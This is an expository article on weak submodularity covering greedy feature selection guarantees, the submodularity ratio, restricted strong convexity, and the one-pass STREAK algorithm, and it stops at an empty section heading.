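# Alex Dimakis and coauthors on weak submodularity and explaining neural network predictions

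## Choosing a few features from many, and what was known before 2016

Subset selection is the problem of choosing a few items from a large collection that are worth as much as possible together. Alex Dimakis, then in the electrical and computer engineering department of the University of Texas at Austin, published two linked papers on it between 2016 and 2018, both with Ethan Elenberg as first author. *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity*, written with Rajiv Khanna, also at Texas, and Sahand Negahban of Yale, extended known guarantees for simple greedy selection beyond linear regression. It was posted in December 2016 and appeared in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2018. *Streaming Weak Submodularity*, written with Moran Feldman of the Open University of Israel and Amin Karbasi of Yale, introduced STREAK, an algorithm that looks at each item only once, and used it to explain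 the predictions of an image classifier. It came out as a preprint in March 2017 and at the NIPS machine learning conference later that year.

### The problem and the greedy method

Both papers start from the task of choosing, from N items, the subset of at most k items that maximizes a set function f, which assigns a number to every subset. In statistics the items are usually features, the measured quantities from which a model predicts an outcome, and f measures how well a model restricted to the chosen features fits the data. A model with few features needs fewer measurements and is easier to interpret. In the second paper's image application, the items are regions of a picture.

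The obvious method is to try every subset of size k. With 30 items and k = 5 there are 142,506 subsets, which can be checked quickly if f takes a microsecond to compute. In the image application, each evaluation of f runs a large neural network, which Elenberg and colleagues say can take a few seconds. At two seconds per evaluation, the search would take more than three days for one picture. With 80 items and k = 20 there are about 3.5 × 10^18 subsets, and checking them all would take over a century even at a billion per second.

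Cleverer exact methods do not get around this in general. Das and Kempe (2008) note in *Algorithms for subset selection in linear regression* that the problem is NP-hard even for linear regression. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time polynomial in its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. So people use approximation algorithms instead. An algorithm's approximation ratio is the fraction of the best achievable value that it is guaranteed to reach on every instance.

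The standard approximate method is greedy. It starts with nothing, adds the single item that raises f the most, and repeats until it has k items. For 80 items and k = 20, that takes 1,410 evaluations of f. Statisticians call the method forward stepwise selection, or forward regression. At each step they refit the model once for every candidate feature and keep the feature that helps most. By 2011 every commercial statistics package included it. The method never removes an item once it has been added, which raises the question of how much worse its result can be than the best set of k items.

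### Diminishing returns

The classical answer applies to functions with diminishing returns. Suppose a museum can afford two of three cameras. Camera A would cover rooms 1, 2, 3 and 4, camera B rooms 1, 2 and 5, and camera C rooms 3, 4 and 6. Let f be the number of rooms the installed cameras cover.

The marginal gain of an item is the increase in f from adding it to a set already chosen, f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) for an item j and a set S. Camera B has a marginal gain of 3 in an empty museum and of only 1 once camera A is up, because A already covers rooms 1 and 2. An extra camera never uncovers a room, so f never falls when the set grows; such a function is monotone. And the marginal gain of a camera never rises as the museum installs others. That second property is submodularity. Formally, f is submodular if for every set S contained in a larger set T, and every item j outside T,

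f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {j}) − f(T).

Greedy selection takes camera A first, for 4 rooms, and then B or C, for 1 more. It ends with 5 rooms, while B and C together would have covered all 6. Greedy selection can therefore miss the optimum even here, but its shortfall is bounded. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that for any monotone submodular function with f(∅) = 0, greedy selection of k items reaches at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of the best value that any k items can give. This fraction is 75% for k = 2. As k grows, it falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63%, but never below that. It does not depend on the size of the collection. Feldman and Ward (2026) state in *On Maximizing a Weakly Submodular Function over a Matroid Constraint via the Greedy Algorithm* that no polynomial-time algorithm has a better ratio for this whole class of functions.

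### Why regression does not fit

The usual measure of a regression's fit is R², the share of the variance in the outcome that the model accounts for, which runs from 0 to 1. R² is monotone, since the model can always give an extra feature a coefficient of zero. But it is not always submodular, because it does not always have diminishing returns. Two features that are useless on their own can account for much of the variance when used together.

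Suppose someone wants to predict a parcel's weight from the weight of the cart carrying it and the combined weight of cart and parcel. Carts vary a great deal in weight and parcels very little. The cart's weight alone doesn't help predict the parcel's, and the combined weight alone is hardly any better, since nearly all of its variation comes from the cart. But subtracting the cart's weight from the combined weight gives the parcel's weight exactly. The marginal gain from the combined weight is therefore almost zero on its own and much larger once the cart's weight is included, so the 1978 theorem does not apply.

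Statisticians call a feature like the weight of the cart a suppressor. In 2008 Das and Kempe showed that R² is submodular when there are no conditional suppressors, but they later described this condition as a strong one. Most other guarantees for greedy regression at the time relied on coherence, the largest correlation between any two features. Those guarantees usually fail once the coherence is much above 1/k, so a single pair of moderately correlated features can be enough to void them. A third group of results used weaker conditions on the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, but these results were about recovering the true coefficients of a model that has only a few features. None of this theory could explain why greedy selection often did very well on data with strong correlations.

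### The submodularity ratio

Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, replaced the yes-or-no property with a number. Let L be a set of items already chosen, and S a set of at most k further items. Add up the gains that the items of S would each bring if they joined L alone, and divide by the gain from adding all of S at once. The submodularity ratio γ is the smallest value this quotient takes:

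γ = min over L and S of [ sum over j in S of ( f(L ∪ {j}) − f(L) ) ] / [ f(L ∪ S) − f(L) ]

Here L is any subset of a reference set U, and S is any set of at most k items disjoint from L. If f is submodular, the quotient is never below 1, because the items' separate gains add up to at least their joint gain. The more the items in some set depend on one another for their value, the closer γ comes to 0. A monotone function is weakly submodular if its ratio is at least some γ above 0.

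For linear regression, Das and Kempe proved that forward stepwise selection reaches an R² of at least 1 − e^(−γ) times the best R² that any k features can give. Here γ is defined with the set that the greedy algorithm selects as the reference set U. The guaranteed fraction is the familiar 63% when γ = 1, 33% when γ = 0.4, and under 10% when γ = 0.1. For very small γ, it is roughly γ.

At any step, there is a gap between the value of the greedy algorithm's current set and the optimum. Adding all the features of the best set at once would close that gap. By the definition of γ, their separate gains add up to at least γ times the gap. There are at most k of these features, so at least one would close a fraction γ/k or more of the gap on its own, and greedy picks a feature at least as good. Each step therefore leaves at most 1 − γ/k of the gap, and after k steps at most (1 − γ/k)^k of the original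 gap remains, which is no more than e^(−γ). According to Feldman and Ward, Harshaw and colleagues later proved that no polynomial-time algorithm has a better guarantee for weakly submodular functions in general.

Computing γ is another matter, since the minimum runs over a huge number of sets. Das and Kempe gave a lower bound for it in more familiar terms. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of any 2k features, after scaling every feature to variance 1. It is close to 0 when some feature is nearly a combination of others. They showed that γ is at least λ, and often a good deal larger. (They also proved a weaker guarantee, 1 − e^(−γλ), for orthogonal matching pursuit, a cheaper greedy method that ranks candidate features by their covariance with whatever the current model leaves unexplained and so avoids a refit for each one.)

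### A regression where greedy fails

A small γ can mean a real failure. In an appendix to the first paper, Elenberg and colleagues construct a regression with three features and k = 2 in which greedy selection does as badly as one likes. The outcome y and the features are vectors of length 1, and a number z sets how weak the individual features are. With z = 0.1 they are:

- y = (1, 0, 0)
- feature 1 = (0, 1, 0)
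- feature 2 = (0.1, 0.995, 0)
- feature 3 = (0.2, 0, 0.980)

Feature 1 corresponds to the cart, and feature 2 to the cart with its parcel. Feature 3 is a mediocre measurement of y with its own noise.

| Features in the model | R² |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.04 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.04 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.049 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |

Greedy selection picks feature 3 first, because its R² of 0.04 is the highest of any single feature. Feature 1 would then add nothing and feature 2 adds about 0.009, so greedy selection ends with features 3 and 2 and an R² of about 0.049. Features 1 and 2 together predict y perfectly, with an R² of 1, since y is 10 times feature 2 minus 9.95 times feature 1. As z shrinks towards 0, the greedy pair's R² goes to 0, while the best pair's stays at 1.

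The submodularity ratio γ reflects this. Starting from the empty set, features 1 and 2 have separate gains of 0 and 0.01 and a joint gain of 1, so the quotient is (0 + 0.01)/1 = 0.01. After greedy chooses feature 3, the quotient for the same pair falls to about 0.0096, which is the minimum. With γ this small, the theorem guarantees just under 1% of the optimum, which is close to no guarantee. Greedy got 4.9%, consistent with the theorem.

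Das and Kempe computed the ratio on two real data sets, one with 15 features for predicting house prices in Boston and one with 29 World Bank indicators for predicting life expectancy in 65 countries. These were small enough to find the true optimum by exhaustive search for k from 2 to 8. Both covariance matrices were nearly singular, meaning that some features were almost combinations of others, as in the three-feature example. But the outcomes were not related to those features in the way that makes forward stepwise selection do badly. The ratio stayed above 0.2, and forward stepwise selection was optimal or close to it throughout.

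The bound was loose in the same experiment. In most cases γ was below 0.4, which guarantees only about a third of the optimum, but greedy achieved nearly all of it. This is partly because γ is a minimum over many sets, including some that barely improve the fit. When Das and Kempe left out the sets that would have raised the current R² by no more than 20%, the ratio rose to 0.8 or more. Two small data sets are thin evidence about regression in general, but they suggest that greedy's failure in the three-feature example is not typical.

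### The question open in 2016

The greedy argument works for any monotone set function that starts from 0 and has a ratio γ above 0, not only for R². Das and Kempe (2018) later stated the guarantee in this general form in *Approximate Submodularity and its Applications*. The hard part is showing that γ is above 0. For linear regression, Das and Kempe derived their eigenvalue bound from an explicit formula that gives the best R² on a set of features in terms of covariances. Most other models have no such formula. In logistic regression, for example, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, a computer has to search for the best coefficients numerically, and one can't calculate beforehand from a covariance matrix how much a feature will add.

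Before 2016, researchers had analyzed greedy methods for models of this kind, sometimes under quite similar assumptions, but had not connected them to submodularity. It was still unknown whether, beyond linear regression, some recognizable property of a model's loss function, which measures how poorly the model fits the data, keeps γ away from 0. Such a property would give greedy selection a comparable guarantee relative to the best possible k features.

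## The theorem of 2016 to 2018 that extended greedy guarantees beyond linear regression

Elenberg and colleagues based their guarantee for greedy selection on curvature. A model's fit, plotted against its coefficients, forms a hill with the best fit at the top. The guarantee holds if the hill is neither too flat nor too sharply curved, even without a formula for the height of the top.

### Curvature between sparse vectors

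Let β be the vector of a model's coefficients, one per feature, and l(β) the fit the model reaches with them. Usually l is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed outcomes. A model that uses only the features in S has a zero in β for every other feature. The value of S is the most that such a model can improve on a model with no features:

f(S) = max of l(β) − l(0), over all β that are zero outside S

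The gradient ∇l(x) lists how fast l rises as each coefficient increases from its value in x. It gives a straight-line forecast of l at another point y, namely l(x) + ⟨∇l(x), y − x⟩, where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up. Since the hill bends downwards, the true l(y) falls short of this forecast. Two constants bound the shortfall:

(m/2)‖y − x‖² ≤ l(x) + ⟨∇l(x), y − x⟩ − l(y) ≤ (M/2)‖y − x‖²

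The left-hand inequality is restricted strong convexity (of the loss, −l), and the right-hand is restricted smoothness. A large m means the fit bends away from the forecast quickly, which limits how much a whole group of features can add. A small M means the fit doesn't bend away too quickly, so a feature with a steep gradient is sure to add a decent gain by itself.

"Restricted" means that the inequalities need to hold only when x and y have few nonzero entries. Without that restriction, m would be 0 in any regression with more features than observations, because some change to the coefficients would leave every prediction the same. Negahban introduced the condition in earlier work with other colleagues.

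### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 of the paper is a lower bound on the submodularity ratio:

γ ≥ m/M

As before, γ covers sets L inside a reference set U and groups S of at most k further features. The constant m must hold for vectors with up to |U| + k nonzero entries, while M must hold only for pairs of vectors that have up to |U| + 1 nonzero entries and differ in a single entry. When greedy selection picks k features, U is the set it picked, so these limits are 2k and k + 1.

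The proof compares the joint gain of S with the separate gains of its features, using the gradient at the best coefficients for L. Let ∇_S be the part of that gradient for the features in S.

1. **Joint gain.** Adding all of S moves the coefficients by some vector v. By strong convexity, the gain is at most ⟨∇l, v⟩ − (m/2)‖v‖². This expression is largest when v = ∇_S/m, where it equals ‖∇_S‖²/(2m). (The entries for L play no part, because the gradient is already zero there.)
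2. **Separate gains.** Now add one feature j, and change only its coefficient, by an amount t. By smoothness, the gain is at least t∇_j − (M/2)t². Setting t = ∇_j/M makes this ∇_j²/(2M), and refitting the other coefficients can only help. Over all the features in S, the separate gains therefore add up to at least ‖∇_S‖²/(2M).

Dividing the second bound by the first cancels the gradient and leaves m/M. The argument doesn't use a formula for the best fit, so it works beyond linear regression.

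In linear regression with features scaled to variance 1, M is 1 and m is the smallest eigenvalue λ from Das and Kempe's bound, so the theorem reproduces their result. In the three-feature example where greedy selection fails, features 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.995, so the smallest eigenvalue for that pair is 1 − 0.995 = 0.005. This is a valid lower bound, but it is half the pair's true quotient, which is 0.01 starting from the empty set.

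The bound can be much further off. If a data set records a person's weight in both kilograms and pounds, shifting weight from one coefficient to the other changes no prediction, so m = 0 and the theorem gives only a lower bound of 0. But either feature alone brings the full gain, so the quotient for the pair is 2, above the 1 that submodularity requires. Curvature is therefore sufficient but not necessary for weak submodularity. Since m can't exceed M, the theorem can never show that a function is fully submodular.

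In logistic regression, each observation contributes curvature in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of a yes. This is at most 1/4, which keeps M finite, but it approaches 0 as predictions become certain, and m can too. One remedy is to penalize the squared size of the coefficients, which adds curvature η in every direction. Elenberg and colleagues show that γ is then at least η/(η + C) with high probability, where C is an upper bound on the curvature from the data. This guarantee applies to the penalized fit. Without the penalty, they need stronger assumptions about how the features are distributed, enough observations, and coefficients of limited size.

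### Three algorithms and their guarantees

The paper applies the bound to three methods, which differ in how often they refit the model. Individual ranking scores every feature alone and keeps the k best. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) adds the feature whose gradient entry is largest in absolute value, refits the model once, and repeats. Forward stepwise selection refits the model for every candidate at every step. To choose 50 features from 200, ranking takes 200 fits, OMP takes 50, and forward stepwise selection takes 8,775.

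| Method | Guaranteed share of the best fit | If m/M = 0.5 | If m/M = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual ranking | ¾(m/M)² | 19% | 0.8% |
| OMP | 1 − e^(−m/M) | 39% | 10% |
| Forward stepwise | 1 − e^(−γ) | at least 39% | at least 10% |

Ranking has the weakest guarantee because it ignores overlap between features, so it would keep both a weight in kilograms and the same weight in pounds. The M in its guarantee must also cover changes in up to k coefficients at once, which can make M much larger. For small k, another bound in the paper, m/(kM), can be better. Sakaue's *On Maximization of Weakly Modular Functions* (2019) later improved the ¾(m/M)² bound to (m/M)².

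The guarantee for OMP follows from the two steps of the proof above. Let g be the size of the largest gradient entry at some stage. Adding the corresponding feature gains at least g²/(2M). The best set contains at most k features that OMP has not yet chosen, and none has a gradient entry larger than g, so their joint gain is at most kg²/(2m). That joint gain is at least the gap between the current fit and the optimum. Each step of OMP therefore closes at least a fraction m/(kM) of the remaining gap, and after k steps at most e^(−m/M) of the initial gap is left. If m/M = 0.5 and k = 20, each step closes at least 2.5% of the remaining gap, and 20 steps close at least 39.7% of the initial gap.

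The guarantee of 1 − e^(−γ) for forward stepwise selection carries over from linear regression. Since γ is often well above m/M, this guarantee can be considerably better than the one for OMP.

The result for OMP was new even for linear regression. Das and Kempe had proved a guarantee of 1 − e^(−γλ), and the new result removes the factor γ from the exponent. If γ = 0.4 and λ = 0.2, the guarantee rises from 8% to 18%. Sakaue found that OMP can also add several features per round and keep a guarantee of the same form. When Sakaue tested this on satellite image data, choosing 100 of 666 features, it saved a lot of time and hardly reduced the fit until the number of rounds fell to 10.

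### Extra steps, and the coefficients themselves

Greedy selection can make up for a small γ by choosing more features than the set it is compared with. After r steps, its fit is at least 1 − e^(−γr/k) of the best fit with k features. If γ stays at 0.5, the guarantee is 39% after k steps, 63% after 2k and 92% after 5k. But γ has to hold for the larger set of r features, and it can only fall as that set grows, so the guarantee need not approach 100%.

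All of this concerns how well the model fits, and a statistician may care more about whether the coefficients are right. Two quite different sets of coefficients can fit almost equally well if the hill is flat. Strong convexity rules this out, and Theorem 6 of the paper turns the fact into a bound. Let β* be any vector with s nonzero entries, such as the true coefficients, and let β̂ be the greedy estimate after r steps. If greedy selection has reached at least a fraction C of the fit of the best model on the features of β*, then

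‖β̂ − β*‖² ≤ (4/m²)G² + (4/m)(1 − C)(l(β*) − l(0))

G is the length of the vector formed by the s + r largest entries of the gradient at β*. When β* is the true parameter vector, G reflects only noise in the data. The other term comes from greedy selection's shortfall, and extra steps reduce it. Both terms grow when m is small.

Elenberg and colleagues apply this to a regression whose features come from a Gaussian distribution in which every pair has a correlation of 1/2. The error goes to 0 as the number of observations n grows, provided r grows in proportion to s log n and n grows fast enough relative to the number of selected features. An earlier analysis of OMP doesn't cover such data, because in a similar model where every pair of features has correlation a, it requires a to be at most 1/(s + 1), or about 0.09 for ten true features. Where both analyses apply, the earlier one can give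 a bound that is better by logarithmic factors.

### The experiments

The experiments compare greedy methods with the Lasso, the standard alternative, which fits all features at once and penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, but it controls the number of features only indirectly and shrinks the remaining coefficients. A variant the paper calls Lasso-Pipeline uses the Lasso only to choose features, then refits without a penalty.

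The synthetic test used logistic regression with 600 observations and 200 features, 50 of which had a true effect, with results averaged over 20 runs. Forward stepwise selection and a version that can also drop features did best. OMP was slightly behind, and Lasso-Pipeline was noticeably further back. Ranking was worse than OMP on every measure, including fit, recovery of the true features and accuracy on new data. The plain Lasso found more of the true features than ranking did, but its shrunken coefficients hurt its fit. Beyond 50 features, the greedy methods began to fit noise in the training data.

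The paper describes these features as heavily correlated, but the test is fairly mild. The process that generated them has a coefficient of 0.3, which gives a correlation of about 0.3 between neighbouring features and 0.09 between features two places apart.

The other data set was RCV1, a collection of news texts, with 10,000 training samples and 47,236 features. Forward stepwise selection was too slow to run. OMP reached the highest log-likelihood, ahead of Lasso-Pipeline, but with 300 features all the methods were about equally accurate on new texts. Neither experiment tests the theorem directly, because that would require an exhaustive search for the best feature set, which is computationally infeasible even when choosing 50 of 200 features.

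### How small the guarantees can be

In the Gaussian example with correlations of 1/2, the paper's proof gives a lower bound on γ of about 1/128, or slightly less for a finite sample. This guarantees that forward stepwise selection achieves at least 0.8% of the best fit. The guarantee rises to 63% only if the method selects 128 times as many features as the set it is compared with.

Most of this loss comes from the proof's allowance for random variation in the data. With unlimited data, m/M in this example would be 1/2, for a guarantee of 39%. The guarantee would be weaker if M had to cover changes in 2k coefficients instead of only one, because m/M in this example would then be 1/(2k + 1) even with unlimited data, or about 0.05 for k = 10.

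Recent applications show a similar gap between the guarantee and the actual result. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) uses Theorem 1 to analyze the choice of training examples for fine-tuning language models. The worst-case bound was 0.07, but in cases small enough for exhaustive search, greedy selection reached 99.99% of the optimum on average. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026), which selects whole tasks for fine-tuning, estimated the submodularity ratio directly and found it to be at least 1 for every pair of sets sampled. This suggests that pairs with a ratio below 1 are rare, but it doesn't prove that the function is submodular, because the sample may have missed some.

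### Could another algorithm do better?

For weakly submodular functions as a class, 1 − e^(−γ) is the best guarantee possible in polynomial time when the only constraint is the size of the set. Harshaw, Feldman and colleagues proved this in *Submodular Maximization Beyond Non-negativity* (2019) by hiding a random set T of k items, with value 1, in a much larger collection. A set's value depends only on its size unless it contains unusually many items of T. An algorithm that doesn't know T will almost never try such a set, so its queries don't help it find T, and it returns k items worth about 1 − e^(−γ).

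This result assumes that the algorithm can learn about f only by evaluating it on sets. An algorithm for regression can also look at the data, and the hard functions in the proof are not regressions, so the theorem doesn't rule out better guarantees for the functions that Elenberg and colleagues had in mind. For the functions in Theorem 1, the separate gains add up to at most M/m times the joint gain, where M covers changes in several coefficients. Sakaue proved that such a limit doesn't make the problem easier in general. Even with γ = 1 and a limit close to 2, no algorithm that evaluates polynomially many sets can guarantee more than 63%.

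### One item per group

Many problems restrict more than the number of items. In *Weakly Submodular Maximization Beyond Cardinality Constraints*, Chen, Feldman and Karbasi (2017) summarized a video of about seven and a half minutes by choosing one frame from each 25-second segment, 18 in all. In a genetics problem, they allowed at most one of the letters A, C, G and T at each position of a sequence. Both rules are matroid constraints. In a matroid, every subset of an allowed set is allowed, and some item from a larger allowed set can always be added to a smaller one to give another allowed set. The rank r is the size of the largest allowed sets, which here is the number of segments or positions.

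Greedy selection adapts easily by taking the best item that the rule still permits at each step. For submodular functions, it is guaranteed to reach at least half the optimum, a result known since 1978. For weakly submodular functions, Feldman and Ward showed in September 2026 that it has no constant guarantee for any γ below 1.

Their counterexample has n items. Two of them, o and v, share a group, and each of the others has its own group. At the start v is worth twice as much as any other item, so greedy selection takes v first and can no longer take o. But o makes the other items more valuable, so that their total value grows like the logarithm of their number instead of staying below a fixed limit. For γ = 0.5, greedy selection never gets more than about 2.44. The optimum is 7.3 with a thousand items and 14.2 with a million, so greedy selection's share of the optimum falls from 33% to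 17% and keeps falling as n grows.

A month later, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Weak Submodularity Meets Matroids*, determined how fast the guarantee falls. Up to a constant factor, it is

max{ γ/r, γ² / (1 + √(γ(1 − γ)r)) }

For a fixed γ below 1, this shrinks like 1/√r, so quadrupling the number of groups halves the guarantee. Their counterexample uses many pairs like o and v instead of one. They also proved explicit lower bounds, which for γ = 0.5 guarantee that greedy selection reaches at least 5% of the optimum with 18 groups and 2.8% with 100.

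Adding randomness removes the dependence on r. Residual Random Greedy, which Chen and colleagues studied, finds the best item in each group that is still open, judging each item by its separate gain. It then adds one of these items at random and repeats. On average it reaches at least 1/(1 + 1/γ)² of the optimum, which is 11% for γ = 0.5, however many groups there are. Randomness helps in Feldman and Ward's example because, with γ = 0.5, o becomes a better choice than v once two of the other items have been added. The algorithm can therefore choose v over o only in its first two steps, which happens with a probability of about 2/n.

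Thiery and Ward's *Two-Sided Weak Submodularity for Matroid Constrained Optimization and Regression* (2021) improved the analysis of this algorithm. They added a second parameter β, which limits how the function responds to removing items, and proved a guarantee of γ/(γ + β). For submodular functions, where both parameters are 1, the guarantee is one half, compared with one quarter under the original formula.

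In practice, the plain greedy algorithm seems to avoid these problems. Chen and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well on synthetic regressions, the video and the genetic sequences, and that the plain one performed better on many of their real-world instances.

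## The one-pass selection algorithm of 2017 and its guarantee

Forward stepwise selection goes through the whole collection once for every item it adds. To choose 80 features from 4,692, it evaluates f 372,200 times, and every feature has to stay available until the end. That is a problem when the data don't fit in memory or when each evaluation is slow. *Streaming Weak Submodularity*, by Elenberg and colleagues, asks how well an algorithm can do if it reads the items one at a time in a single pass, can store only a small part of them, and can't get back any item it discards.

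Sieve-Streaming, an algorithm from 2014, already worked well for submodular functions. It keeps an item if its marginal gain reaches a threshold. Let f(OPT) be the value of the best k items, and suppose the threshold is f(OPT)/(2k). If the set fills up, each of its k items gained at least that much, so the set is worth at least half the optimum. If it doesn't fill up, every optimal item outside the set had a gain below the threshold when the algorithm rejected it, and because of diminishing returns, that gain cannot have risen since. Adding all of these items now would gain less than half the optimum, so the set must already be worth at least half. Alaluf, Ene and colleagues (2020), in *An Optimal Streaming Algorithm for Submodular Maximization with a Cardinality Constraint*, note that no one-pass algorithm can guarantee more than half unless its memory grows in proportion to the length of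 the stream.

The argument fails for weakly submodular functions, because an item that adds little when it arrives may become valuable later, after the algorithm has discarded it.

### An order that defeats every one-pass algorithm

Elenberg and colleagues turned this difficulty into an impossibility theorem. Take n items of type u, n items of type v, and a large number of dummy items that never affect f. If u(S) and v(S) count the items of each type in S, let

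f(S) = min{2u(S) + 1, 2v(S)}

With a limit of 2n items, the best choice is all the u and v items, which together have value 2n. The function is monotone, and its submodularity ratio is 0.5. For example, starting from the empty set, including a u item adds 0 to the value and including a v item adds 1, but including both adds 2.

Now suppose the u items and the dummies arrive first. Every set of these items has value 0, so evaluating f can't distinguish them, and until the first v item arrives the algorithm can choose what to keep only by position in the stream. In the worst case, the u items are in the positions it is least likely to keep, so an algorithm with room for 1% of the stream keeps about 1% of them. With n = 100, that is one u item on average. Even if the algorithm then keeps all 100 v items, its final value is about 3, while the optimum is 200. A larger n and a smaller share of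 memory can make the result arbitrarily bad, even for randomized algorithms. This can't happen with a submodular function, because an item with no value on its own adds no value to any set.

The theorem doesn't apply to algorithms that read the stream several times, a case Elenberg and colleagues left open. It also depends on the order in which items arrive. If the same items arrive in random order, on average only one of the 100 u items comes before the first v item. A rule that accepts any item with a gain of 1 would then take a v, a u, another v and so on, and finish with a value of about 100, half the optimum.

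Another way around the theorem is to restrict the functions. In *Streaming Methods for Restricted Strongly Convex Functions with Applications to Prototype Selection*, Gurumoorthy and Dhurandhar (2018) proved a guarantee for any order when the loss has restricted strong convexity and smoothness. Their simplest algorithm computes each feature's gradient entry with all coefficients at zero and keeps the k features with the largest entries. It reaches at least m/M of the best fit, where M covers changes in up to k coefficients. They argue that this doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because their conditions also put an upper limit on the quotient that defines γ. The v items exceed any such limit once n is large enough, because each gains 1 on its own and all n together also gain 1, which makes their quotient n.

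But that limit can grow with k in an ordinary regression too. In the earlier example with correlations of 1/2, the guaranteed share is 1/(k + 1), or 4.8% for k = 20, even with unlimited data. The guarantee is constant only in that it doesn't depend on the stream's length. Elenberg and colleagues wanted a guarantee that depends only on γ.

### How STREAK works

STREAK builds on a rule with a target value τ. The rule starts with an empty set and adds an arriving item if the set has fewer than k items and the item's marginal gain is at least τ/k. A full set therefore has a value of at least τ. If τ is too high, hardly any items qualify, and if it is too low, the set fills up early with items that add little. A good τ is some fraction of f(OPT), which nobody knows in advance.

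STREAK runs its selection rule for many targets in parallel. Let b be the highest value of any single item so far. The targets are the powers of 1 − ε between roughly b/(9k²) and bk, where the user chooses ε to set their spacing. When b rises, STREAK drops the lowest targets and starts runs for new, higher ones. Starting a run late doesn't change its result, because no earlier item was worth τ/k on its own, where τ is the run's target, so the run's set would still have been empty. At the end, STREAK returns the best set from any run, or the best single item if that is worth more.

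The algorithm doesn't need γ as an input, which is useful because γ is hard to compute and a single new item can change it drastically. The proof requires one run whose target is close to a certain fraction of f(OPT). That fraction depends on γ, but the range of targets is wide enough. By the definition of γ, the best single item is worth at least γ/k of the optimum, which keeps the required target below bk. The target could fall below the bottom of the range only if γ were less than 4/(3k), and in that case the best single item meets the guarantee by itself.

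Each run stores at most k items and evaluates f at most once per arriving item. For k = 80, there are at most 147 runs with ε = 0.1 and 13 with ε = 0.75. In general, memory grows like (k log k)/ε, whatever the length of the stream, and the number of evaluations grows like (N log k)/ε. Although STREAK makes only one pass, it can need more evaluations than a method that makes many. With 4,692 features and k = 80, it could need about 694,000 evaluations at ε = 0.1, nearly twice as many as forward stepwise selection, but about 66,000 at ε = 0.75. The runs are independent, so several processors can share them.

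### The guarantee for random order

The proof considers a single run with target τ. Let p be the probability, over the random order, that the run ends with a value below τ.

1. **If p is small,** the run usually reaches τ, so its expected value is at least (1 − p)τ.
2. **If p is large,** the set usually doesn't fill up, so the run seldom turns an item away for lack of room. The next optimal item to arrive is equally likely to be any of those still to come. By the definition of γ, its expected gain is at least γ/k times the difference between what the remaining optimal items are worth together and what the current set is worth. The run may reject the item for gaining less than τ/k, but then it loses less than τ/k. While the first half of the optimal items arrive, at least half are still to come, and a random half of the best set is worth at least 1 − e^(−γ/2) of the optimum on average. Adding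 up the gains over that first half gives an expected value of at least ½[γ(p − e^(−γ/2)) f(OPT) − 2τ].

The bound in case 1 falls as p rises, and the one in case 2 grows. With the τ that the proof uses, they meet at p = 2 − √(2 − e^(−γ/2)), which is the worst case. STREAK's expected value is therefore at least this fraction of the optimum:

(1 − ε)(γ/2)(√(2 − e^(−γ/2)) − 1)²

For γ = 1, the proof sets τ to 9% of the optimum, and at the worst p the run reaches τ 18% of the time. Multiplying these gives a guarantee of 1.6% of the optimum. The table compares STREAK's guarantee, with ε close to 0, with two others.

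| γ | STREAK, random order | Best single item, k = 20 | Forward stepwise selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 5% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.28% | 2.5% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 0.003% | 0.5% | 9.5% |

For small γ the guarantee is roughly γ³/32, so halving γ divides it by about eight.

For moderate k, the random-order guarantee is weaker than the one the best single item provides. That item is worth at least γ/k of the optimum in any order, and STREAK always returns a set worth at least as much as that item. The random-order theorem improves on this bound only when k is above 181 for γ = 0.5, or above 61 for γ = 1. Its value is theoretical. It shows that a one-pass algorithm can guarantee a share of the optimum that doesn't shrink as k grows when items arrive in random order, which the impossibility theorem rules out for the worst order.

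### How loose the guarantee is, and what came later

The figure for γ = 1 looks odd because functions with γ = 1 are submodular, and Sieve-Streaming guarantees half the optimum for submodular functions. In the reviews published by NIPS (2017), one reviewer called STREAK's guarantee relatively low and asked whether the algorithm could match existing ones in this case. According to the final paper, STREAK performs the same computation as the best known algorithm when the function is submodular, so the gap comes entirely from the analysis.

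The argument for Sieve-Streaming shows that, for any target τ, the threshold rule reaches at least the smaller of τ and f(OPT) − τ. *Streaming Submodular Maximization with Differential Privacy* (2022) states an equivalent bound. One of STREAK's targets is always just below half the optimum, so STREAK reaches at least (1 − ε)/2 of the optimum for submodular functions, whatever order the elements arrive in. This argument doesn't apply when γ is below 1, and it is unclear how much of the gap is real. Elenberg and colleagues call their bounds "nontrivial but somewhat loose".

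Later work on random-order streams has mostly dealt with submodular functions. *Beyond 1/2-Approximation for Submodular Maximization on Massive Data Streams* (2018) showed that Sieve-Streaming can still reach only about half the optimal value when items arrive in random order. Liu, Vondrák and colleagues (2021), in *Cardinality constrained submodular maximization for random streams*, got arbitrarily close to 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the optimal value with a different method, which cuts the stream into short windows and takes from each the item that helps most, on average, across partial solutions of several sizes. They also proved that doing better would take memory proportional to the length of the stream. Buchbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Streaming Algorithms for Submodular Maximization under Random Arrival Order*, obtained results for matroids and other constraints, again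 for submodular and linear functions.

Several papers from 2019 and 2020 went beyond submodular functions by assuming that an item's gain can grow only by a limited factor as the set grows. If that factor is at most 2, a version of the Sieve-Streaming argument guarantees a third of the optimum, whatever order the items arrive in. The assumption excludes the u items, whose gain can go from 0 to 1. Unfortunately, it also excludes suppressors in a regression, such as the weight of the cart.

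STREAK's 2017 guarantee still seems to be the best known for a one-pass algorithm on general weakly submodular functions. Zhang and colleagues included no one-pass algorithm when they reviewed earlier work in October 2026, though they were studying the ordinary greedy method.

### The Phishing experiment

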